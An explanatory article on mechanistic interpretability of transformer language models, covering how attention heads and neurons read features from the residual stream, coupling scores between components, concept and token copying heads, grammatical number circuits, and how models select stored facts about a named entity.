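The neuron in the last row reads a mixture of two features. Its output depends on how far the player reading exceeds the country reading, and doesn't show how strong either one is. For example, values of 0.5 for "player" and 0.2 for "country" would also give 0.1. A researcher who looked only at the texts that activate this neuron most would probably label it "player" and miss the effect of the country feature.

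Real models also normalise the activation before each block reads it. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a fixed scale and shift. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, works out that one can fold everything except the division into the readers' weights and biases. What remains is

z = (r · x) / σ(x) + b

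where σ(x) is the standard deviation. Since σ(x) depends on the whole vector, a strong feature weakens the reading of every other feature at that token, even those at right angles to it. The ratios between readings survive, but a neuron's threshold does not shrink with them. If other features at "Jordan" doubled σ(x), the player and country readings would fall from 0.9 and 0.6 to 0.45 and 0.3. The neuron would then compute 0.45 − 0.3 − 0.2, which is below zero, and switch off.

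### Fixed weights, attention and gating

The "noun" and "player" readers get different results because they have different weights. Training sets those weights, and they stay the same for every input, so this kind of selection can't depend on the question in the prompt. A head whose value-output matrix passes on country information will do so whenever it attends to "Jordan".

The model recomputes attention weights for every input, but each weight is a single number that multiplies everything the head copies from a token. If the weight on "Jordan" rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the head copies eight times as much country information and eight times as much of anything else that its value-output matrix lets through. Changing the weight can't change which properties the head copies from a token, because that matrix is fixed. For one question to bring in the country and another to bring in the player,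 either different heads have to attend to the name or the model has to filter the information after it is copied.

Neurons can do that filtering, which is usually called gating. Suppose that a head copies 0.6 · country from the name to the word "is" in "The capital of Jordan is", where the stream also has a "capital wanted" feature with a value of 1.0. A neuron at "is" that computes

ReLU(country + capital wanted − 1.2)

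outputs 0.4. In "The currency of Jordan is", the capital feature would be absent, and the neuron would output 0 even if the head had copied exactly the same thing. This is the same kind of logical AND that can combine "Michael" with "Jordan".

Either attention or gating can make a property matter in one sentence but not in another. To tell which is responsible, a researcher can run the second sentence with the attention weights from the first. If the property still has no effect, a change in attention didn't cause the difference.

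### Measuring whether a reader can receive what a writer sends

A reader can use a writer's output only if the writer adds something in the directions that the reader's weights pick up. Elhage and colleagues proposed a score for this that researchers can compute from a model's weights, without running it on any text. Wang extends the score from pairs of heads to any writer and reader, and calls it the coupling coefficient:

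C = ||RW|| / (||R|| ||W||)

The writer adds to the stream through the matrix W, the reader takes from it through the matrix R, and RW applies W and then R. The bars stand for the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C is 0 when nothing the writer adds can reach the reader. It is 1 only when the writer and reader each use a single direction and those directions coincide. For two neurons, C is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the writer's output vector and the reader's input weights.

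In the invented example, a neuron that writes along "player" has a C of 1 with the player reader, 0 with the noun reader and about 0.71 with the neuron that reads the mixture. A neuron that writes along "country" would also have a C of about 0.71 with the mixture neuron, although it would switch that neuron off. C measures how well two components line up but doesn't show whether one excites or suppresses the other.

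For larger matrices, C² is a weighted average of the squared cosines between the writer's output directions and the reader's input directions, with more weight on the directions that each uses most strongly. If their orientations were random, C² would average exactly 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions in the stream, which corresponds to a C of about 0.036 in GPT-2 small. C² would also be 1/d if the writer and reader both used every direction equally, even though the reader would receive everything written. A high C therefore indicates selective alignment, not the amount of information that could pass.

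Between two heads there are three possible connections, because the earlier head's output can enter the later head's queries, keys or values.

### Narrow channels between particular heads

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) looked for one example of each connection, mainly in GPT-2 small. Two of their examples come from sentences such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had traced how the model predicts "Mary". A duplicate-token head detects that "John" has appeared before and passes this information to inhibition heads through their values. The inhibition heads then change the query of a "mover" head, so that it attends less to "John" and copies "Mary" to the output.

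Merullo and colleagues already knew which heads communicate, so they could check whether they could detect this from the weights. When they scored whole matrices, heads with a known connection did not reliably score higher than random ones. They then used singular value decomposition, which rewrites a head's matrix as a sum of 64 parts that each read one direction and write one direction. The connections stood out when they scored these parts separately. One part of an inhibition head scored five standard deviations above the average for that head's parts, and the duplicate-token head communicated with the inhibition heads mostly through two of its parts. These channels thus take up one or two dimensions of a 768-dimensional stream.

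They found no such channel for keys when they tested the link from a previous-token head to an induction head. An induction head copies whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. If a text has mentioned "Jordan Ellis" and "Jordan" comes up again, the induction head makes "Ellis" more likely. It finds the right place because the previous-token head has recorded, at "Ellis", that the word before was "Jordan". They tested only one example of each connection, so the negative result can't establish that links through keys are generally wider.

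To test whether the model uses the channels, the researchers deleted one part of one inhibition head at a time. They measured the mover head's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". Deleting the best-aligned part usually reduced this score by 7–14%, though it made little difference for one of the four inhibition heads. The effect was modest, but the other inhibition heads were still working.

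A second intervention showed that one of the channels encodes the order of the names and nothing about who John is. The researchers replaced an inhibition head's output with a vector along this channel and varied the vector's size, using 200 sentences, half of which mentioned "John" first. Scaling the vector down made the mover head avoid whichever name came first, and scaling it up made the head avoid the second, regardless of which name the sentence had repeated. The same manipulation of random heads or of other parts had no comparable effect.

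Merullo and colleagues found that GPT-2 uses a three-dimensional subspace to track the positions of items in a list. When a list is long, the items crowd together in this subspace and the model recalls them less reliably. Adjusting the activations or weights involved often improved accuracy on the list task by more than 20%.

### A map of every possible connection

Wang computed C for every writer and every later reader, not just for heads with a known function, in seven models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Pythia families. The largest model has 6.9 billion parameters, and even GPT-2 small has about 630 million such pairs. Averaged over queries, keys and values, 70–89% of each model's head pairs were more than two standard deviations from chance. In untrained models, only 2–3% were that far from chance on either side.

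These percentages include pairs that line up less than chance would predict. In GPT-2 small, 55% of pairs connected through keys were above chance and 34% below, while 25% of pairs connected through values were above and 65% below. In two Pythia models whose training Wang followed, the above-chance pairs appeared within the first thousand steps and most of the below-chance pairs appeared later. A head that writes outside the directions another head reads doesn't affect what that head reads, so below-chance alignment could help the model keep properties separate. Wang leaves open why it is most common for values.

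"Far from chance" here means many standard deviations from chance, and the differences themselves can be small. For one pair of heads in GPT-2 small, the paper puts the trained weights 15.7 standard deviations above chance and perfect avoidance 36 below. Those figures imply a C of about 0.043, compared with 0.036 for random orientations. The pair is quite typical, since the median for above-chance connections through keys was 16 standard deviations above chance.

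Some connections between neurons are much stronger. Wang found 2,066 pairs in GPT-2 small with a cosine of at least 0.5, where we would expect none by chance. On ordinary text, the activity of the two neurons in these pairs had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs, so at least some of the alignment seems to matter when the model runs.

The map also shows a link that Merullo and colleagues could not locate in a narrow channel. The same previous-token head was the best-aligned writer to the keys of all five induction heads in GPT-2 small. The two results are compatible if the link is spread over more than a couple of directions. Wang then grouped GPT-2 small's heads by their strongest connections, and one group of 30 contained all five induction heads. Replacing the group's outputs with their averages removed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy from a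 repeated sequence of random tokens. Replacing only the five induction heads' outputs removed 60.8%, and replacing those of random groups of 30 heads removed about 2%.

Wang also looked for directions that many heads share. He added up every head's coupling with each direction, kept the ten highest-scoring directions, and picked the two that carry the most information about position relative to information about the token. Deleting these two directions throughout the model removed 82–96% of the copying ability in six models, while deleting two random directions removed at most 3%. The comparison leaves out the seventh model, GPT-Neo, because random deletions alone removed 60–98% of its copying ability.

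The deletion was more selective in the three GPT-2 models than in the three Pythia models. In the GPT-2 models, it raised the prediction loss on ordinary text by 1.3 to 3.4 nats. The rise in GPT-2 small was 1.6 nats, which cuts the typical probability of the correct next token to about a fifth of what it was. This is serious damage, but less than the 7.0 nats from deleting the two directions in which GPT-2 small's activations vary most. In the Pythia models, the loss rose by 8.1 to 9.7 nats, which leaves almost no useful prediction, so their failure to copy is poor evidence that the two deleted directions have a special role in copying.

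Wang stresses that the map shows potential connections, not which ones the model uses on a given input. A head may be able to read "country" at "Jordan" and still copy nothing from the name in a particular sentence, because it attends elsewhere or because no earlier component wrote "country" there. Weights can rule out a direct connection, but showing that one was used requires intervening on a running model.

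### Widely read directions and private ones

A direction could be written by one component and read by a few others, or it could be read by components throughout the model. The inhibition channel in GPT-2 is narrow, though several heads use it to write to the same mover head. The best evidence for widely read directions comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), whose experiments mainly used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

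Gurnee and colleagues wanted to find the directions that make a model more likely to say a particular word. At each layer, they measured how a tiny change to an activation would alter the model's final-layer activations at that position and later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts. Multiplying this average by the output matrix gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving an activation slightly along the "France" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to say "France" now or later. They call the set of combinations of a few of these directions the J-space.

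To test how many components respond to one direction, the researchers replaced "France" with "China" inside the model and left the rest of the activation unchanged. They made the same swap for prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and the model answered each as if the prompt had been about China. Across countries, months, animals and number words, swaps like this produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. They worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries and in none of 48 for numbers. The model may use other directions for small numbers, or the method may have found the wrong directions for them.

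A successful swap shows that the components behind all these answers respond to the direction, but not that they depend on it. Anthropic reports in its summary of the work that the model could still recall simple facts when the researchers blocked its use of the J-space.

The weights are consistent with many components reading J-space directions. In the middle layers, the next MLP block responds about ten times as strongly to J-space directions as to random ones, while it responds no more strongly to the directions that individual neurons write than to random ones. Some of this is expected, because the method selects directions by their effect on the output, and a direction that later layers did not respond to would have little effect. J-space directions also line up more with the value and output weights of attention heads than with the query and key weights, so heads seem to copy this information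 between tokens more than they use it to choose where to attend.

What a component can read from an ambiguous token also depends on its layer. Gurnee and colleagues blended the embeddings of two countries and placed the blend after phrases such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In early layers, the activation changed smoothly as the proportions of the blend changed. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched abruptly at some intermediate proportion. A component in an early layer would therefore read a mixture, while one in a later layer would read mostly a single country. The blends were artificial and each combined two countries, so a name that could be a country or a person may behave differently.

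Another experiment suggests that a model can hold one property in more than one form, for different components to read. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped the "Spanish" direction for "French". The model answered "French" when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The components that continue the text must get the language from something the swap didn't change.

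That source need not be a private channel, since any number of components might read it. Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence that processing outside the J-space is divided into separate modules with their own functions. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations. It is mostly unknown how many components read each of the directions that make up the rest.

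## Do different heads take meaning, spelling and grammar from the same word?

A language model can repeat a word from earlier in a text by copying it token by token, or by copying its meaning and working out the tokens from that. Translation requires copying the meaning because the tokens have to change, but a nonsense string has no meaning to copy, so the model has to copy its tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that models do both, mostly with different attention heads. They studied Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b, all open models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters.

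### Finding heads that copy whole words

Induction heads already explained how a model copies one token at a time. To find heads that copy whole words, the researchers used multi-token words and names, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". Each prompt contained a string of random tokens, then "waxwing", then the same random string, then "w". A model that detects the repetition will predict "ax".

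In a second version of each prompt, other random tokens replaced everything before the repeated string, so "waxwing" never appeared in full. The researchers took one head's output from the first version and inserted it into the second, at the last random token before the final "w". The next token at that point is "w", so a head that copies only the next token would not make "ax" more likely later. A head that carries the whole word would, and they scored each head by this effect:

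concept-copying score = average of [P(second token) with the head's output inserted − P(second token) without it]

P is the probability that the model gives to the word's second token after the first. The average covers 1,024 names from a dataset of simple facts (for example, that Paul Chambers plays bass). A separate token-copying score uses random tokens in place of the name and measures the effect on the next token.

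A head that copies several tokens in a row, whatever they are, could also get a high concept-copying score. To check for this, the researchers measured each head's effect on the second of several random tokens. In every model, the largest effect for random tokens was at most a third of the largest effect for names.

Few heads scored highly on both measures. The two scores were unrelated in Llama-3-8b and negatively correlated in the other three models. Token heads and concept heads also attend to different tokens. When Llama-2-7b is about to repeat "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane", its token heads attend to "window" and its concept heads to "ane". Earlier layers can combine all the pieces of a word at its last piece, as they do at "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan".

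This difference in attention makes the evidence less direct, because two heads that read activations at different positions can copy different things without reading different parts of the same activation. At a name that is a single token, such as "Jordan", both groups would have to read the same vector.

### Removing one group of heads at a time

To see what each group does, Feucht and colleagues gave the models a list of ten words followed by a matching list with its last entry missing. The second list could hold English translations of the first, synonyms, antonyms or an exact copy. In the nonsense version, both lists contained the same random tokens. The researchers then replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring heads of one type with their averages over ordinary text. In Llama-2-7b, this had the following effects:

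| Task | Without concept heads | Without token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| Copying nonsense | Little change | Fails |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |

A model can still copy English words after either set of heads is removed, because it can copy them by meaning or by token. Llama-3-8b gave similar results. In OLMo-2-7b, however, removing the concept heads also made the model worse at copying nonsense, and in Pythia-6.9b, removing the token heads also made it worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms. The researchers have no good explanation for the Pythia result. They suggest that the two functions may be partly fused in that model, which was trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, while the others were trained on at least 2 trillion.

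They also repeated the test on Llama-2-7b with words of a fixed length. The separation was clearest for words of two or three tokens. It was weaker but still visible for single-token words, and removing the concept heads did less damage to translation from French. Token heads may therefore carry some meaning when a word is a single token, the case where both groups of heads have to read the same activation.

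Removing token heads can make a model paraphrase a whole sentence instead of copying it. Feucht and colleagues gave Llama-2-7b the same literary sentence twice and let it continue. The unmodified model repeated the sentence word for word. With its top 32 token heads removed, the model kept "opalescent light" and "fiery orb", but changed "in many cases" to "many times" and left out "not without pleasure". Llama-3-8b, also with 32 token heads removed, rewrote a short Python loop as more compact code that did the same thing.

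This is probably because the remaining concept heads still supply the meaning of what comes next. Little in the model now specifies the exact tokens, so it produces one of the wordings that fit the meaning. The "dual-route" name comes from a similar pattern in psychology. After a brain injury, one patient read "canary" aloud as "parrot", presumably because he could reach the word's meaning but not its letters. The evidence for paraphrasing is a few examples of varying quality. With 32 heads removed, Pythia-6.9b added a claim that the comments mentioned in the original sentence were generally true.

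A more controlled experiment tested whether concept heads carry meaning independently of language. The researchers took the outputs of Llama-2-7b's top 80 concept heads while it translated a word from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them while it translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model tended to produce the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese. If the heads had copied the Italian spelling, the model should have produced Italian.

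Other heads, called function vector heads, seem to carry the choice of language. Their outputs represent the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. Moving these outputs from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one made the model translate the German word into English. The same exchange failed to switch Chinese to Italian, so the result depends on the languages. In both Llama models, the highest-scoring concept head is also the highest-scoring function vector head, so the two roles overlap in at least that head.

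### Applying two sets of weights to one activation

A second study avoids the problem of different positions by applying both groups' weights to the same activation. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tested whether the "king" and "queen" arithmetic of word vectors works better on the part of an activation that concept heads read. They used only Llama-2-7b. For capital cities, the procedure has four steps:

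1. Take the 80 heads with the highest concept-copying scores, out of 1,024 in the model. For each head, multiply its value matrix by its output matrix, then add up the 80 results:

   L = sum over the 80 heads of W_V · W_O

2. Run the model on "She travelled to Athens" and record the activation x at the last token of "Athens", at a chosen layer. Do the same for "Greece", "China", "Beijing" and the other words in the task.
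3. Multiply each activation by L.
4. Compute x(Athens) · L − x(Greece) · L + x(China) · L, and find the word whose transformed activation is nearest to the result. The answer is correct if that word is "Beijing".

The researchers call L a concept lens. Because L is a matrix, multiplying the three activations by L and then combining them gives the same result as combining them first and then multiplying by L. The lens therefore adds no information about capitals, but it changes how much each direction counts when measuring distance. The raw sum may already be close to "Beijing" in meaning but far from it in spelling or other irrelevant ways, and L can shrink those differences so that "Beijing" becomes the nearest word.

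Nearest-neighbour accuracy was 80% with the lens, compared with 47% with raw activations. On capital cities, the arithmetic did as well as the model did with five worked examples in its prompt. Summing the matrices of all the model's heads worked less well on such tasks, so passing the activation through attention weights does not alone explain the gain.

The researchers built a token lens in the same way from the top 80 token heads. It was the better lens for tasks that change a word's written form, such as

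coding − code + dance = dancing

It was also much more accurate than raw activations at identifying a word's first letter. The same activation therefore gives more accurate results for meaning with one set of weights and for spelling with another, which roughly fits the idea of separate readers of one vector.

The advantage was uneven, however. The arithmetic worked less well for "-ing" forms than for capital cities, although both follow a regular pattern, and its wrong answers were often words already in the sum. For adverbs, comparatives and superlatives, neither lens beat the sum of all heads. Some failures reflect the test more than the model. For "likely" and "unlikely", the arithmetic would require likely − unlikely to equal unlikely − likely, which is true only if the two words have the same vector. Relations such as first letters are also a poor fit, because many words share one answer.

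L shrinks some directions in an activation without discarding any completely, so despite the paper's title, it doesn't strictly project onto a subspace. Each head's matrix has rank at most 128, but the sum of 80 of them has the full rank of 4,096. To test whether the weak directions matter, Feucht and colleagues used singular value decomposition to rank L's directions by strength and set the weaker ones to zero. Performance held up with only 256 directions left, a sixteenth of the total. A fairly small subspace is therefore enough for each lens, but the two subspaces could still share some directions.

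The lens is also a research tool, not a step in the model's computation. It sums heads from different layers with equal weight, whereas in the model each head reads its own layer's activation and attends with varying strength. Good accuracy shows that the heads' weights can separate the information. The evidence that the model relies on these heads comes from experiments in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that remove them.

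### Grammatical number

In the arithmetic tests, making a noun plural worked through both lenses, but making a verb plural worked only through the token lens. The researchers suggest this is because making a noun plural changes its meaning as well as its spelling, as with "cow" and "cows", while making a verb plural changes only its spelling. The verbs "searches" and "search" describe the same action, and the subject determines which one is used.

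To choose the right form of a verb, a model has to get the grammatical number from its subject, which may be several words back. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, traced this process in Pythia-70m, a small model with six layers and 512-dimensional activations. They trained sparse autoencoders on its embedding table and on the output of each attention and MLP block. They ran the model on pairs of sentence openings, such as "The man that the dog bites" and "The men that the dog bites", and looked for features whose values barely overlapped between the singular and plural versions.

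Nearly all the grammatical number features at nouns were strong for plurals and weak for singulars. The researchers conclude that the model marks the plural and treats the singular as the default. Features in the embedding tables of Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b followed the same pattern, with one exception in Llama.

The grammatical number of these nouns is available without context, because "man" and "men" are different tokens with different embedding rows. In Pythia-70m, the first MLP block produces strong plural features from the token's own embedding row alone. A noun such as "deer", which is the same in singular and plural, would need an earlier word to determine its number, as in "One deer".

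To find out which features affect the verb, Solinsky and Pakhomov swapped a feature's value at the noun with its value in the paired sentence. They measured the model's preference for singular over plural forms across 367 verbs, based on the logarithm of each pair's probability ratio and weighted towards the more likely verbs. The strength of a swap is

strength = (preference after swap − original preference) / (preference in paired sentence − original preference)

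A strength of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that changing this one feature moved the preference all the way to that of the other sentence. For sentences like the pair above, the strongest embedding feature in each model gave these results:

| Model | Lowering the feature at a plural noun | Raising it at a singular noun |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 0.46 | 0.69 |

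One feature at the noun therefore has a large effect on a verb several words later. Removing the plural was easier than adding it in Pythia and Gemma, but the reverse was true in Llama, so which is easier depends on the model.

In Pythia-70m, grammatical number can reach the verb by several routes. When the subject comes immediately before the verb, the model needs no attention head to move this information. When other words intervene, heads at the last token can attend to the noun and copy its number directly. One head in the last layer carried 56% of the effect that the main plural-noun feature had on the main plural-verb feature. Other heads copy number from the noun to the next token, such as "that", and later heads pass it on from there.

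The indirect route spreads the plural feature to every token in the following clause, which causes errors. In "The lawyers that the minister", the next verb belongs to "minister" and should be singular, but the plural feature from "lawyers" is also present at "minister". When the researchers removed it there, the model's preference for singular verbs rose. The information the heads copy evidently doesn't link the plural to its original noun well enough to prevent the mistake.

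Solinsky and Pakhomov could not explain why the heads attend to the subject. They removed features one at a time from the query of that last-layer head, and 11.0% of the removals weakened its link to the subject by more than half. Removing a random direction did so 11.6% of the time, so the features they had found in the queries were no more informative than chance. They also did not trace the routes in the two larger models, where they tested only features in the embedding table.

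Other studies have also found a single head that carries the subject's number. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) identified a head that writes number along a single direction, which later neurons use to promote the right verb. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) traced the transport of number in Pythia-1b to one head. But *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021) found no single head that was strongly involved in GPT-2 small, so whether one head carries number may depend on the model or the method.

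These findings make it doubtful that grammar belongs to the token route. In Pythia-70m, the output direction that most favours plural verbs such as "are" and "have" also favours French "sont", Portuguese "são" and Italian "hanno". These are also plural verbs but are spelled differently from the English ones, so the direction can't be tracking English spelling alone. Grammatical number is not fully separate from meaning either. One of the model's plural-noun features is strongest for people ("women", "teachers"), another for objects ("lamps", "buckets"), and a third for words related to art and religion.

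The token lens's success with plural verbs may therefore reflect grammar that happens to be visible in spelling. But the lens measures how a verb's own activation changes with its form, while Solinsky and Pakhomov followed grammatical number from a noun to a verb the model had yet to write. Nobody has checked whether the heads that carry number in Pythia-70m are the same kind as the token heads in Llama-2-7b.

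### Heads with several jobs, and names with several meanings

Sound may be another property that a head takes from a word. *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme* (2025) describes a head in Llama 3.2 that attends from the end of a rhyming prompt to the word that needs a rhyme. The head's output corresponds to similar-sounding words, such as "back" for "track", so it seems to copy sound. The match is approximate, and the model's responses did not reliably rhyme.

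A head's label also depends on the test that produced it. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, examined heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 on a broad range of text and found that they rarely behaved as a narrow task had suggested. They had already studied one early head for its role in computing line width. On ordinary text, it also connected the pieces of long words and the two parts of years such as 1776, which the tokenizer splits into "1" and "776". The head's queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for each of these unrelated functions.

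Another head in Haiku matched line endings by sound. It attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" and copied the line break literally, as an ordinary induction head would. The inexact match affected only where the head attended. A single label such as "sound head" or "token head" would therefore describe only part of what it does.

The concept heads in Llama-2-7b could also have other functions. Feucht and colleagues chose them by their score on one artificial task, and some heads ranked highly for both kinds of copying. Removing 80 heads shows that translation depends on the group, but not that every head in it reads only meaning. The evidence better supports two overlapping groups that differ in emphasis than two completely separate ones.

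Almost all the tests of meaning also used ordinary words. Names helped to identify the concept heads, but each name appeared among random tokens that gave no clue who or what it referred to. The model only had to reproduce the name, so a head could score well by carrying the name as a unit, without distinguishing between people who share it.

Feucht, Wallace and Bau came closest to testing ambiguity when they placed phrases before their words. Their currency task used "You will have to pay in", partly because a word like "real" is both Brazil's currency and a common adjective. When they gave the model each word alone, accuracy on currencies was much lower. This suggests that some of the information the lens needs is missing until earlier words supply it, though removing the phrase slightly raised accuracy for the capitals of well-known countries.

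A more direct test of the separation could compare "Jordan" in two other phrases from the same study: "She travelled to Jordan" and "I am a big fan of Jordan". If the two groups of heads read separate parts of the activation, the token lens should give nearly the same result for both phrases. The concept lens should place "Jordan" near other countries in the first and nearer to athletes or other famous people in the second. If the token lens's results changed as much as the concept lens's, its weights would be capturing meaning as well as spelling.

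## How does a question select one fact from everything stored at a name?

By the middle layers of a model, the activation at "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan" can carry his sport, his country and many other facts about him. Most questions need only one of them. In "Michael Jordan is from the country of", the question comes after the name, so the activation at the name is the same as in "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model has to select the right fact at a later position.

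### The three-step account

Most recent work on this problem starts from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They describe a fact as a subject (the entity in question), a relation (the kind of fact, such as country of origin) and an attribute (the answer). In their account, recall takes three steps:

1. As the model processes the name, its MLPs add facts about the subject to the activation at the name's last token.
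2. Attention carries information about the relation to the final position of the prompt.
3. Heads at the final position attend to the name and extract the attribute that fits the relation.

They traced these steps with attention knockout, which blocks one group of positions from attending to another and measures how much the prediction suffers.

The account does not explain how heads with fixed weights extract the right attribute. The question might change which heads attend to the name, or other components might filter what the heads have copied.

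### Partial support from several components

*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in Pythia 2.8B. It found that the model adds up partial evidence from several components, and that the right answer scores highest because both the subject and the relation support it.

A token's score before softmax is called its logit. Multiplying a component's output at the final position by the output matrix shows how much that component directly raises or lowers each logit. The researchers could also work out how much of a head's effect came from "Colosseum" and how much from "country of". They found four kinds of contribution:

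- Subject heads attend mainly to "Colosseum" and raise facts about it, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
- Relation heads attend mainly to the words that state the relation, and raise many countries regardless of the subject.
- Mixed heads attend to both. They raise "Italy" from the subject and a range of countries from the relation.
- The MLPs at the final position also raise many countries, without favouring Italy.

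These invented numbers follow the same pattern:

| Component | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Mixed heads | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| MLPs | 0.8 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 5.3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

"Italy" would tie with "Rome" if only the subject heads contributed, and with "Spain" if only the relation heads did. Adding the two sets of scores and applying softmax over these three words gives "Italy" a probability of about 89%.

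Subject heads supply much the same facts whatever the question is. For the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raised "basketball" significantly. The wrong fact reaches the final position but does not become the answer, because nothing in the question supports it.

Chughtai and colleagues tested what each subject head reads by applying its matrices directly to the activation at the subject's last token, as if the head attended to nothing else. Some heads gave a sport and others a country, so different heads copy different facts from one name. No head gave a sport for Stephen Hawking. The heads' categories don't match questions exactly, however. One head gave basketball but no other sport, while another gave several related facts about a country, including its currency and cities.

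Relation heads seem to ignore the subject almost entirely. Replacing the top relation heads' activations with those from another run did not lower performance on average, although preliminary results suggest that relation heads in larger models depend more on the subject.

The boundaries between these kinds of head depend partly on how the researchers defined them. They called a head a subject head if the subject contributed more than ten times as much as the relation to the head's effect on the right answer, a relation head if the reverse was true, and a mixed head otherwise. Their dataset was small and hand-written, and they measured only direct effects on the logits, which leaves out anything a head contributes through later components.

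Subject heads work in only one direction, which may help explain the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned "A is B" fails to answer questions that start from B. A head that reads "Amman" from "Jordan" does not help the model answer which country Amman is in. Chughtai and colleagues describe their evidence for this explanation as indirect.

### What one head copies from one token

A head may copy information that has no direct effect on the output but matters to a later component. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) developed a method in *InversionView* that can detect such information. They reason that an activation records whatever is common to all the inputs that would produce nearly the same activation. If an activation stays almost unchanged across many sentences whose subject is John, and changes whenever the subject does, it records that the subject is John and little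 else.

To find inputs that produce similar activations, researchers train a second model to generate text from an activation. They run each generated text through the original model and keep those whose activation falls within a set distance of the starting activation. A researcher then reads the remaining texts and looks for what they have in common. Unlike a probe, this method doesn't require guessing beforehand which property to look for.

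One clear case of selective reading comes from a tiny transformer with two layers of one head each, trained to read a string of letters, then one of those letters again and a colon, and to state how often that letter appeared in the string. After the first layer, the activation at the repeated letter carries both the letter's identity and its count. In the second layer, the head at the colon attends almost entirely to that letter. Texts that produce a matching activation at this point share the count but contain different letters, so the head has copied the count and left out most of the letter's identity. Swapping head outputs between prompts confirmed that the count reaches the colon by this route.

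Huang and colleagues also tried the method on heads in the upper layers of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, while it recalled facts. The matching texts could share abstract knowledge about the subject, and could sometimes be used to predict that the model would answer wrongly. The researchers meant to show that the method works on larger models, not to identify which head moves which attribute. The sport and country heads in Pythia are better evidence for that.

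### A proof that one embedding can hold every answer

How much machinery a model needs to select one fact depends on how it stores its facts. The *Fact Finding* team couldn't explain how Pythia's MLPs stored athletes' sports. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues analysed a simpler arrangement in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), where the vector for a name already contains every answer and a small MLP only has to select one.

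Their theory has N subjects and R relations. Each relation pairs every subject with a different attribute from a pool of N attributes. Because all relations share this pool, an attribute doesn't reveal which relation it answers. A city, for example, could be someone's birthplace or current home.

The embedding of a subject consists of R blocks, one for each relation. Each block contains the code for the right answer, a list of 1s and −1s that is 6 log₂ N entries long. The researchers prove that N codes of this length exist in which the dot product of any two is at most three quarters of what a code gives with itself. One further entry identifies the relation, so Theorem 4.1 states that a single-layer transformer can answer every question correctly with an embedding dimension of

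d = 6R log₂ N + 1

They call the embedding a superposition of its attribute vectors, meaning their sum. Each attribute vector is nonzero only in its own block.

Take an invented person, Jordan Ellis, whose birthplace is Lima and whose home is Oslo. With four cities in the pool, the theorem would use codes of 12 entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic:

- Amman = (1, 1)
- Lima = (1, −1)
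- Oslo = (−1, 1)
- Cairo = (−1, −1)

The embedding of the name holds the code for Lima, then the code for Oslo, then a zero. The embeddings of the relations hold only a number in the last place:

Jordan Ellis = (1, −1, −1, 1, 0)

birthplace = (0, 0, 0, 0, 1)

home = (0, 0, 0, 0, 2)

The head at the final token attends equally to the name and the relation and doubles the result, which amounts to adding the two embeddings. If the question asks for her home, the sum is (1, −1, −1, 1, 2). The MLP then computes a penalty for each block,

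p = 2 · |block number − relation number|

and replaces every entry v in that block with

ReLU(v − p) − ReLU(−v − p)

If p is 0, this returns v unchanged. If p is 2 or more, both terms are zero, because v is only ever 1 or −1. Finally, the MLP adds the blocks together:

| Question | Birthplace block | Home block | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| birthplace | p = 0, gives (1, −1) | p = 2, gives (0, 0) | (1, −1), Lima |
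| home | p = 2, gives (0, 0) | p = 0, gives (−1, 1) | (−1, 1), Oslo |

The facts about Jordan Ellis and every other subject are stored in the embedding table, not in this MLP. The MLP works for any subject whose embedding has the same layout, and its width grows only with the logarithm of the number of subjects. The total number of parameters is still about the same as in earlier constructions that store facts in attention or MLP weights.

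The theorem also has a version with no MLP and one head per relation. The birthplace head copies only the birthplace block, and the home head copies only the home block. Each relation's embedding now contains a code of its own, which the heads use to set their queries. When the question asks for a home, the home head attends to the name. The birthplace head attends to the relation token instead, where all the blocks are zero, so it copies nothing. This takes slightly more room:

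d = 6R log₂ N + 6 log₂ R + 1

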